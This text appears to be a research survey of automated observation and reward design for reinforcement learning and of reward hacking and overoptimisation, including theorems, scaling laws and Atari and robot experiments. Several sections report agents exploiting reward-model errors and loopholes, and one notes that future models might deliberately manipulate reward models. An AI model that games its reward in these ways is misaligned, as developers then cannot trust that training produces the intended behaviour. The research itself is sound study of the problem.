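An archive sorts the scored candidates into a table by the number of observation values and the complexity of the reward code. A new candidate competes only with the one in the same cell, so a design with 10 inputs and a simple reward can survive even if a design with 200 inputs and an elaborate reward scores higher. Without this rule, the search might spend most of its budget on small variations of one early success. After 30 candidates, 15 to 20 cells are typically occupied.

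To produce the next candidate, LIMEN picks a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scores. The language model receives the parent's code and success rate, some of the best and most different designs so far, and recent failures with their error messages. It also gets advice that depends on the parent's success rate. The advice is to redesign the observations or the reward at 0%, and to simplify above 90%.

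A run evaluates 30 candidates, one after another, and costs about $3 to $11 in language-model fees. Training takes one to three GPU hours for a gridworld task and six to seven for a robot task.

### Tasks limited by observations or by rewards

Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three gridworld tasks and two simulated robots. In the easiest gridworld, the agent must pick up a particular object. In the second, it must place one object next to another. The third has four rooms, and the object changes into a different one when the agent picks it up. One robot is an arm that must keep its gripper within an average of 2 centimetres of a moving point. The other has four legs and must stay upright and close to its starting point while random forces push it sideways.

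After each search, the researchers trained ten new agents on the best design. Joint search reached 99%, 99% and 85% success on the gridworlds, 45% on arm tracking and 48% on push recovery. They also ran searches that changed only the reward or only the observations, with the same number of candidates.

Reward-only search reached 19% on the second gridworld and 1% on the third. It uses the default observation, a 7 × 7 view of the agent's surroundings that does not include the objects' positions relative to each other. Observation-only search reached 100% on the easiest gridworld, slightly better than joint search, but 0% on arm tracking, because an untrained arm almost never tracks the point well enough to earn the success reward.

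Reward-only search did best on arm tracking, at 70%. The raw variables already contained the information needed for the task, and the joint search added many more variables. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that this complexity hurt performance and suggest penalising large observations. Joint search is therefore not always the best choice for a single task, but it does not require the designer to know beforehand whether the observations or the reward are limiting the agent's performance.

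### How much does the search contribute?

The researchers also asked the language model for 30 independent designs per task, without feedback, and trained agents on each. The table compares these with LIMEN's best design, showing both its score during the search and its score with ten new agents.

| Task | Independent designs, average | LIMEN's best, during search | LIMEN's best, ten new agents |
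|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 2.1% | 97% | 99% |
| Four rooms | 0.8% | 76% | 85% |
| Arm tracking | 10.9% | 67% | 45% |
| Push recovery | 21.5% | 55% | 48% |

Even the best of the 30 independent designs did much worse than LIMEN's on all four tasks. Feedback may matter more here than in reward search alone, where one large round often did as well as several small ones in the BIRD benchmark. If one in five observation maps and one in five reward functions were good enough, only one in 25 random pairs would have a good enough map and a good enough reward function.

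The last two columns also show that the selection was partly luck. The robot agents' success rates fell in the final test, most sharply on arm tracking, even though they trained for the same number of steps as before. The gridworld agents trained for longer in the final test, which may be why their scores rose.

Results also varied between the five searches that Jaswal and colleagues ran on each gridworld. The best designs reached 97% to 100% on the easiest task and 87% to 100% on the second. On the four-room task, two searches reached 76% and 69%, but the other three stayed below 10%. The 85% in the main results comes from the most successful of these five, so a single search on a task this hard cannot be relied on to produce a usable design.

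### What the generated code contains

The observation code solves part of the task, even though the prompt instructs the language model to help a neural network learn rather than solve the task itself. For the second gridworld, the code finds the nearest free cell next to the target object. For the four-room task, it gives the agent the position of the object to pick up, then switches to the position of the destination once the agent is holding the object. The policy still has to reach these positions, but it no longer has to work out where to go next.

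The code also uses information that the default observation leaves out. It searches the whole gridworld for the relevant objects, including any outside the 7 × 7 view. For arm tracking, it reads the parameters of the target's path and calculates the target's future position. A real robot could not do this for an object moving unpredictably. LIMEN's advantage therefore comes partly from giving the agent more information and partly from arranging it better.

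The rewards can contain loopholes even when the trained agents succeed. The published reward for the easiest gridworld gives 10 for picking up the object and 1 for each step the agent faces it, so an agent would earn more by facing the object for eleven steps than by picking it up. Agents trained on this reward still picked up the object 99% of the time, though longer training might lead them to the loophole.

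LIMEN needs access to the simulator's internal variables and a reliable measure of success. Jaswal and colleagues have not tested it with camera images. They changed the robot tasks and trained new agents with the same observation and reward code. Success at push recovery fell from 50.3% to 17.8% when the pushes were twice as strong, while success at arm tracking fell only from 53.9% to 45.1% when the target moved faster. The code therefore remains somewhat useful when conditions change, but how useful depends on the change.

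### Other ways to divide the work

Several other methods automate more than the reward function, but they leave different parts of the design fixed. LESR (Boyuan Wang and colleagues, 2024) and LERO (Yuan Wei and colleagues, 2025) use a language model to extend existing observations and rewards. *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of actions and training algorithm. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches over the reward function's input variables. RoboForge, from *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), revises a reference motion together with the reward.

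| Method | What it searches | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LIMEN | Observation map and reward | Actions, training algorithm and success measure |
| LESR | Extra features and a bonus reward based on them | Original observations, task reward and actions |
| LERO | Additions to each agent's observations, and the reward | Actions and training algorithm |
| Agent² | Observations, actions and reward, then the training algorithm, network and settings | The simulator and the score |
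| Heng and colleagues | Variables used by the reward, and how it combines them | The agent's own observations and the training algorithm |
| RoboForge | Reference motion and reward | The robot and the task, with a shared observation template |

LOAM searches over observations and actions but keeps the reward fixed. LERO is for teams of agents that each observe only part of their environment. Its language model writes code that infers some of the hidden context from what an agent can observe. It also writes a reward that combines the team's result and the agent's own contribution.

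Agent² automates the most. It first writes code for the observations, uses that code when designing the actions, and takes both into account when writing the reward. It then trains an agent, summarises the results and revises the design. A second stage chooses the algorithm, the network and the training settings. Wei and colleagues report that the first stage improved performance in 83% of the combinations of task and algorithm they tested, and that the second brought further gains in 67%.

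The largest gain from the first stage was 55%, on a simulated four-legged robot, where the score rose from 3,854 to 5,981. The lower score comes from the researchers' own baseline run. The published benchmark for the same software library and algorithm is 4,823, which would make the gain 24%. Agent² also changes observations, actions and rewards within one stage, so these results do not isolate the effect of any one of them.

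### Which variables should a reward read?

A reward function's inputs can differ from the agent's observations. For example, during training in a simulator, a reward can use the exact position of an object that the agent observes only through a camera. Heng and colleagues use the term "reward observation space" for the variables a reward uses and the operations it applies to them.

The method keeps a table that records, for each variable in the simulator, how many earlier rewards used it and an estimate of how much it contributed to success. The estimate divides each reward's success rate equally among its variables, so if a reward uses three variables and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, each gets 0.2. The language model then favours high-contribution variables that earlier rewards have rarely used. Equal division is crude, because a useless variable gets as much credit as the one that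 made the reward work.

The search alternates between choosing new variables and finding new ways to combine the current ones. If success is below a threshold, it keeps looking for new variables. On 20 tasks with a pair of simulated hands, the method did better than Eureka on nine, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. Heng and colleagues attribute the six weaker results to thresholds that were too high. When they lowered the threshold on two of those six tasks, their method narrowly beat Eureka on both.

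They also use a language model to resolve contradictions between a user's description of the task and the code that measures success. If a new task has no success measure, the model writes one, using another task in the same simulator as an example. This removes some manual work, but a mistake in the generated measure would misdirect the whole search.

### Revising the motion as well as the reward

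A reward for "walk sadly" or "take a bow" is hard to write by combining speeds and joint angles. RoboForge has an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, write a reference motion first. The agent specifies the path of the body and the targets for the feet or hands, and a solver calculates the remaining joint angles. RoboForge then rewards the robot for following this motion.

A motion can look right but be too hard for a robot to perform. For a high-stepping walk, the AI agent first designed a trot in which two feet left the ground at once, and the robot's rear legs collapsed. RoboForge examined the attempt, attributed the failure to the motion, and changed it to a walk that lifts one foot at a time. Adjusting only the reward would have kept training the robot to copy a motion it could barely perform.

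Li and colleagues tested RoboForge on 19 tasks with four robots, allowing up to three training runs per task. RoboForge revised the motion in 11 tasks. When 57 people rated videos from 1 to 5, it averaged 3.97, compared with 3.60 for keeping the first motion and reward. Each run started from scratch, so the gain did not come from training one policy for longer.

A reward-only search in the style of Eureka averaged 2.10. It had the same total training budget as RoboForge but tried only four rewards per task, whereas the original Eureka tried 80 in each search. A larger search might have narrowed the gap.

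The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the training tools without RoboForge's procedure. The model introduced reference motions in 16 of the 19 tasks and revised them in seven, and its average rating was 3.61. A capable model can therefore find much of this strategy on its own, although the explicit procedure improved the results.

### Writing the controller directly

Since language models can write observation and reward code, they can also write the program that controls the robot. That program is the policy, so nobody has to design a reward to train one.

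In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code controlled a simulated robot arm using one camera that records colour and depth. After each attempt, the agent received images and a log, worked out what had gone wrong, and rewrote the controller. It also wrote the code that located objects in the image, so it designed the features and the policy together.

The final controllers succeeded in every repeated test of lifting a cube and putting a can in a bin. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions and reached a 91% success rate. The first seven versions never succeeded because the estimated cube positions were off by 5 to 8 centimetres. The agent traced this to a wrong sign and an incompatible camera convention in the conversion from image positions to real positions. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube. The agent identified this problem but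 did not solve it.

These results depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.3, solved none of the three tasks within the same number of attempts. Kumar recommends reward search when training is feasible and top performance matters, and rewriting the controller when a robot has to adapt quickly.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a larger version of this approach, called agentic robotics, in November 2026. *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes how AI agents connect separate skills, such as finding an object and planning a grasp, into a control program. The agents test the program in simulation under varied conditions, look for steps that tend to fail, and revise them.

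In one demonstration, OpenAI's Astra received a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, it built a matching simulation that included how the sponge deforms. The agents then wrote and refined a control program that worked on the physical robot. Ambi Robotics has used the approach to update its parcel-sorting robots. According to 张, tests showed a gain of more than 15,000 parcels per robot per year, or about 41 a day, and the update now runs on about 30% of the company's US fleet.

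The underlying framework comes from *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). A summary of the paper on Hugging Face gives success rates of 93% to 99% when object positions vary, compared with about 20% for robot policies trained without such a program.

People still supply much of what these programs build on. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write robot-control code. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that none of the 12 models matched human-written programs in a single attempt, though extra computation at run time helped close the gap. Those models date from early 2026 or before. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the exact state of every object, so the agents did not have to perceive the objects themselves.

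The approach seems best suited to tasks that divide into clear steps. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) found that general-purpose agents were sufficient for manipulation tasks that mostly require planning. It is less clear how well these agents could write a controller for recovering from a push, which requires fast, continuous adjustments.

Writing the controller directly still requires a definition of success. Kumar's agent received the simulator's reward as feedback after each attempt, and Berkeley's agents need some way to tell which steps failed. The Berkeley work may also involve some reward design. In *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, O'Shei (2026) cites the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* and describes the Berkeley agents as writing reward functions as well as setting up simulations.

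O'Shei also warns that a policy developed in a generated simulation may fit the simulation's assumptions rather than the real world. In one of the Berkeley tests, the robot misjudged the weight of the metal rod and knocked it over. The researchers gave the AI a video of the failure, and it corrected both the simulation and the control program.

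## Why does training on an accurate reward model still go wrong?

Developers usually call a reward model accurate if it predicts most of the comparisons they held back from its training. That accuracy is an average over the held-back data. Reinforcement learning can take the agent beyond the behaviour in that data, because it moves the agent towards whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour that the reward model overrates.

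Suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the data and the reward model overrates it by 10. The state adds only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the average error, so the model still looks accurate. But an agent that stays in this state collects 10 false points per step. If doing the task properly earns 1 point per step, training favours staying there, even if the state's true reward is 0.

Errors in the other direction usually do less damage. If the reward model underrates a rare state by 10, the agent avoids it, which matters only if good behaviour has to pass through it. An error that is the same everywhere may do no damage at all. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, adding a constant to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged, so picking the highest-scoring answer gives the same result. A constant error of 5 is then harmless, while the average error of 0.01 above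 ruins the agent. (A constant does matter when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, as in the ten-step corridor.)

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to handle. In reinforcement learning, the agent causes this shift by learning. Such a shift caused the endless *Pong* rallies in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, where the reward model had learned only from early play.

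### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could mislead at all. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

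A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Two policies can have equal proxy returns but different true returns, and the proxy can still be unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner places some value on each clean room, and the proxy reward for cleaning it may differ from that value.

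| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone earns more than the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen |

The two safe rows depend on the robot either always or never cleaning each room. If it can also choose at random, the first row becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the attic has a true return and a proxy return of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a higher true return, 1.5, but a lower proxy return, 0.5.

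Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. Their first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

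The proof relies on expected return being linear in a policy's discounted visit counts. Return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward times the discounted number of visits to it. A policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some step raises one return and lowers the other, and in an open set of policies that step can be made small enough to stay inside the set.

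With a finite set of policies, there may be no such step. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that every reward function then has a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with respect to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy can only give the same ranking, reverse it, which makes it hackable, or rank them equally, which makes it constant. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that exploit errors in a learned world model, but finds no counterpart there to the guarantee for finite sets.

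This definition counts a pair as hackable even if the two rewards disagree only slightly, or only about policies that training would never produce. It also counts cases where a policy has a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely and would hardly be a problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a narrower definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Their definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts the proxy as hackable only if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

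### When is a low error enough?

Hackability does not depend on how accurate the proxy is. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a low error in the learned reward guarantees low regret for a policy that is optimal under it. The error is the learned reward's average distance from the true reward on the data, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

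Training on an accurate reward model works if the data give every combination of state and action a nonzero probability and the model's average error is low enough. If the average error is ε and a combination has probability p, the error there can be at most ε/p. In the opening example, this limit is 0.01 / 0.001 = 10. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for a combination that rare, the average error would have to be below 0.0001.

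The guarantee is therefore useful in a small grid world but not for a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word replies. The rarest has a probability of at most 1 in 10⁴⁷, so nobody could measure an error low enough to rule out a large mistake on that reply.

For a fixed error ε, the negative result applies when some bad policy visits only combinations whose total probability in the data is below ε. Then a reward model exists that has an error of at most ε and makes the bad policy optimal. This model assigns the maximum reward to every combination the bad policy visits and matches the true reward everywhere else. The bad policy earns the maximum at each step, so no policy can beat it, and the change barely affects the result of the developer's test.

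Collecting different data doesn't always help. If an environment has 1,000 bad policies that visit separate combinations, at least one of them will account for at most 0.1% of any dataset. A chatbot has far more than 1,000 ways to word a harmful answer. Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

Newer theory expresses the same idea with a coverage factor C. In its simplest form, C is the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a combination and how often the data contain it. An agent that spends all its time in the overrated state has C = 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. Multiplying C by the average error of 0.01 gives the 10 false points per step. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds regret in terms of a similar coverage factor and the reward error on the data. The factor can be infinite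 if the policy often gives answers that the data hardly contain.

Better learning algorithms cannot remove this dependence in the worst case. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner, some true reward forces a regret of order

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N).

Here N is the number of data points, |F| is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from, ε is the error of the best of those functions, and R_max is the largest reward. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so some regret remains if none of the functions matches the true reward exactly.

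These are all worst-case results. They prove that a harmful reward model can have low error, but not that ordinary training will produce one.

### The overoptimisation curve

The true reward often rises for a while during training before it falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found this pattern in a wide range of environments and explains it geometrically. The visit counts an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Training first moves the agent's visit counts through the interior in the direction of the proxy, and if this roughly matches the direction of the true reward, both returns rise. Once the visit counts reach a face, they can only move along it, and the movement that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

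For example, suppose a robot earns one proxy point for each room it cleans and one for each cushion it moves, but its owner values a clean room at 1 and a moved cushion at −0.5. The house has four rooms and twelve cushions. If training increases the numbers of cleaned rooms and moved cushions at the same rate, the robot will have moved four cushions when all four rooms are clean, giving a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of 4 − 2 = 2. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving more cushions. When it has moved all twelve, the proxy reward has risen to 16 and the true reward has fallen to 4 − 6 = −2.

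Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

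They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the current policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. In the formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence.

One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gold reward, measured from a starting value of 0, followed the curve

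R = d(α − βd).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Halving β doubles the peak's height and the distance to it.

| d | Gold reward, β = 0.1 | Gold reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 15 | −7.50 | 3.75 |
| 20 | −20.00 | 0 |

These values only illustrate the formula, since reaching d = 5 by sampling would take about 200 billion answers. The researchers fitted the formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

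For reinforcement learning, the curve was R = d(α − β log d). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling both to improve the answers and to make them worse, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy then scores, on average, only 2 above average on the gold reward. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the gold reward never falls as the proxy score rises. This kind of noise lowers α. The researchers attribute the eventual decline in gold reward, and so most of β, to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training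 data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which suggests that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh feedback helps. If developers divide training into k equal stages and fit a new reward model before each one, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in the stages add up to d. Going from one reward model to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains.

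The experiment used the gold reward model in place of human raters, so its curves don't include any difference between what raters choose and what they want. The total error in real training could be larger.

### Newer models and more data

The same curve appears in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

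Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The derivation treats each answer's true reward as a random draw from a normal distribution. Comparisons can help a policy find the best of the answers they cover, but the reward of the best of M answers rises very slowly as M grows. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't make full use of the comparisons. Beyond a KL divergence of about log M from that starting point, the comparisons provide no more information, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

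To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples that gave the peak gold reward. When the labels had no noise, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Under the formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In these experiments, they chose or reweighted existing answers, and they have not yet tested the rule with policy training or human preferences.

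A reward model that scores better on held-out comparisons is not always better for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judge models to pick the better of two stories. Some judges reasoned in writing before answering, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model at every judge size tested. But when the judges provided feedback to train story-writing models, the direct judges produced the writer with the highest peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

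The ratings are Elo scores, calculated from many pairwise contests, as in chess. Writers trained by direct judges lost an average of 60 points between their peak and final ratings, and those trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130. In one comparison of reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters, training raised the judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%. The writer that learned from the trained judge climbed to 803 but then fell to 501, lower than the final rating of 542 for the writer that learned from the untrained judge.

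Raychev and colleagues also tested the same judge at several stages of its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. A developer who keeps the most accurate version may therefore not get the best writer.

It is unclear why the direct judges did better. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model was also a direct judge from the same model family, so it may share some of their preferences. When a different model compared the best stories from each side, it chose the writers trained by direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. Writing could also be repetitive despite a high gold rating. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the writer trained by a direct judge opened with the same line.

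*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes harm-aware measures of ranking accuracy, which account for how damaging a mistake would be for training. They were better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model, including when the researchers changed the dataset or the model that supplied the true reward.

The decline can begin almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, so only an extremely tight limit on it could have prevented this. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

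*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of methods that select among finished answers. In that analysis, the true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

A strict test of a reward model is to freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this for nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They first trained agents and reward models together, using expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. For the test, they used the reward model from each game's most successful run.

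New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though getting good feedback from the start should have made learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, they did much worse. The model's predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

The reward models matched the game scores reasonably well over long stretches of play, but less well from moment to moment. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents could exploit this imprecise timing. For instance, if a model gives the reward for a treasure slightly too early, an agent might collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the treasure and backing away.

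When the reward model kept learning during training, new comparisons corrected such behaviour once it became common. The true score still dropped temporarily in some runs, especially when the labels were noisy, but persistent reward hacking occurred only with frozen models. But keeping people involved did not fix every fault. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward models learned this preference, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart sometimes earned more reward.

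In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied what makes a reward model fail when it is used to train a new agent. On HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, they varied how long the original agent trained while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model ran worse.

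The likely reason is that a good runner produces mostly clips of good running. With 8 million steps, the comparisons covered almost nothing else, so the reward model learned little about how to get from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needed that guidance, but a new agent does because it starts by flailing. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered a wider range of behaviour.

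Their second experiment shows where the false rewards come from. An agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms joined by a doorway. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room. The neural network still had to assign rewards to the outer room, and in places these were higher than any in the inner room. New agents could find these places, and many ended up with almost no true reward.

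Averaging five reward models fixed the problem in this small world. The networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If one overrates a cell by 10 and the other four are right about it, the average is only 2 too high, which may not be enough to attract the agent. With the average, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well with one reward model or five, so testing only those agents would not have revealed the difference.

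These tasks were simple, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the same fixes may not work at a larger scale. The failure matters for general reward models such as RoboReward and Robometer, which are meant to train many different robots. It may not matter to a developer who wants only one trained agent, because they can discard the reward model after training.

### More capable agents and sudden failures

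A flaw in the reward does no harm until the agent can exploit it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents in four environments with deliberately flawed, hand-written proxy rewards. It varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their networks, how long they trained, how finely they could control their actions, and how much noise their observations contained. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward.

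In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. Gradual improvement can cause such a drop. Suppose the intended task always earns 1, while a loophole earns 10 but needs five precise actions in a row. An agent that gets each action right 60% of the time succeeds with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the loophole earns only 0.78 on average. At 70%, it earns 1.68. The agent's best policy is now to use the loophole, and its true reward falls from 1 to 0.

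The evidence on whether larger language models exploit a reward model sooner is mixed. In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the larger policy did not. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the result depended on the judge. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter writer reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The two smallest writers were still near their peaks when measurements ended at around step 460. With a direct judge, larger writers simply reached higher ratings.

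Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding once models were capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The models of 2022 were not that capable, so the smooth curves measured on them don't rule out an abrupt change in more capable models.

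## How do faulty features and sensors lead to reward hacking?

A reward function depends only on its inputs, which may be measured features, camera images, text or the results of a program's tests. Those inputs may leave out something the designer values, or include something that only correlated with success in the training data. A failure may produce the same inputs as a success, and the agent can sometimes change the inputs itself.

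### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a delivery robot divides a budget of 10 between speed and safety, and its owner's true value is √speed + √safety. Because of the square roots, each extra unit of speed or safety adds less value than the one before. An even split gives the highest true value, √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If the reward counts only speed, the agent puts the whole budget into speed, and the true value is √10 ≈ 3.16.

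| Speed (the reward) | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

A robot that starts in the first row improves, as in the overoptimisation curve, and then becomes worse than it was before training.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about rewards that omit things people care about. They assume that everything people care about draws on shared, limited resources, and that the reward rises with each attribute it includes. If the agent's changes to the world settle down, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the reward includes speed but not safety. If any safety were left, the agent could give up a little of it, use the freed resources to increase speed and get more reward, so its changes would not have settled yet.

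In the robot example, the loss is limited because safety can't fall below 0. A second theorem gives the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or bad state, and some attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Suppose the true value is instead −e^(−speed) − e^(−safety), and safety can go negative to represent accumulating damage. An even split between speed and safety is then worth about −0.01, but a speed of 20 with a safety of −10 is worth about −22,000.

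Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, but the true value is the sum of all four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. If the rewarded pair starts at 1 each and the omitted pair at 7 each, the total is 16. As the system increases the rewarded pair, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach 0. Rewarding any other pair would also eventually lead to a loss.

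A designer can also use the model to decide when to change the reward. An attribute's sensitivity is the true value gained per extra unit of resource spent on it, which for the delivery robot is 1/(2√x). At a speed of 1 and a safety of 9, the sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.17, so the owner should reward speed. When speed and safety are both 5, both sensitivities are 0.22 and the owner should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly switching the reward to the most sensitive attributes keeps improving the outcome, as long as the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. But a designer can switch only to attributes they have thought of. Inverse reward design instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete description of it.

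This kind of reward hacking requires a trade-off between what the reward measures and what it leaves out. If the safest way to drive were also the fastest, an agent rewarded only for speed would still drive safely.

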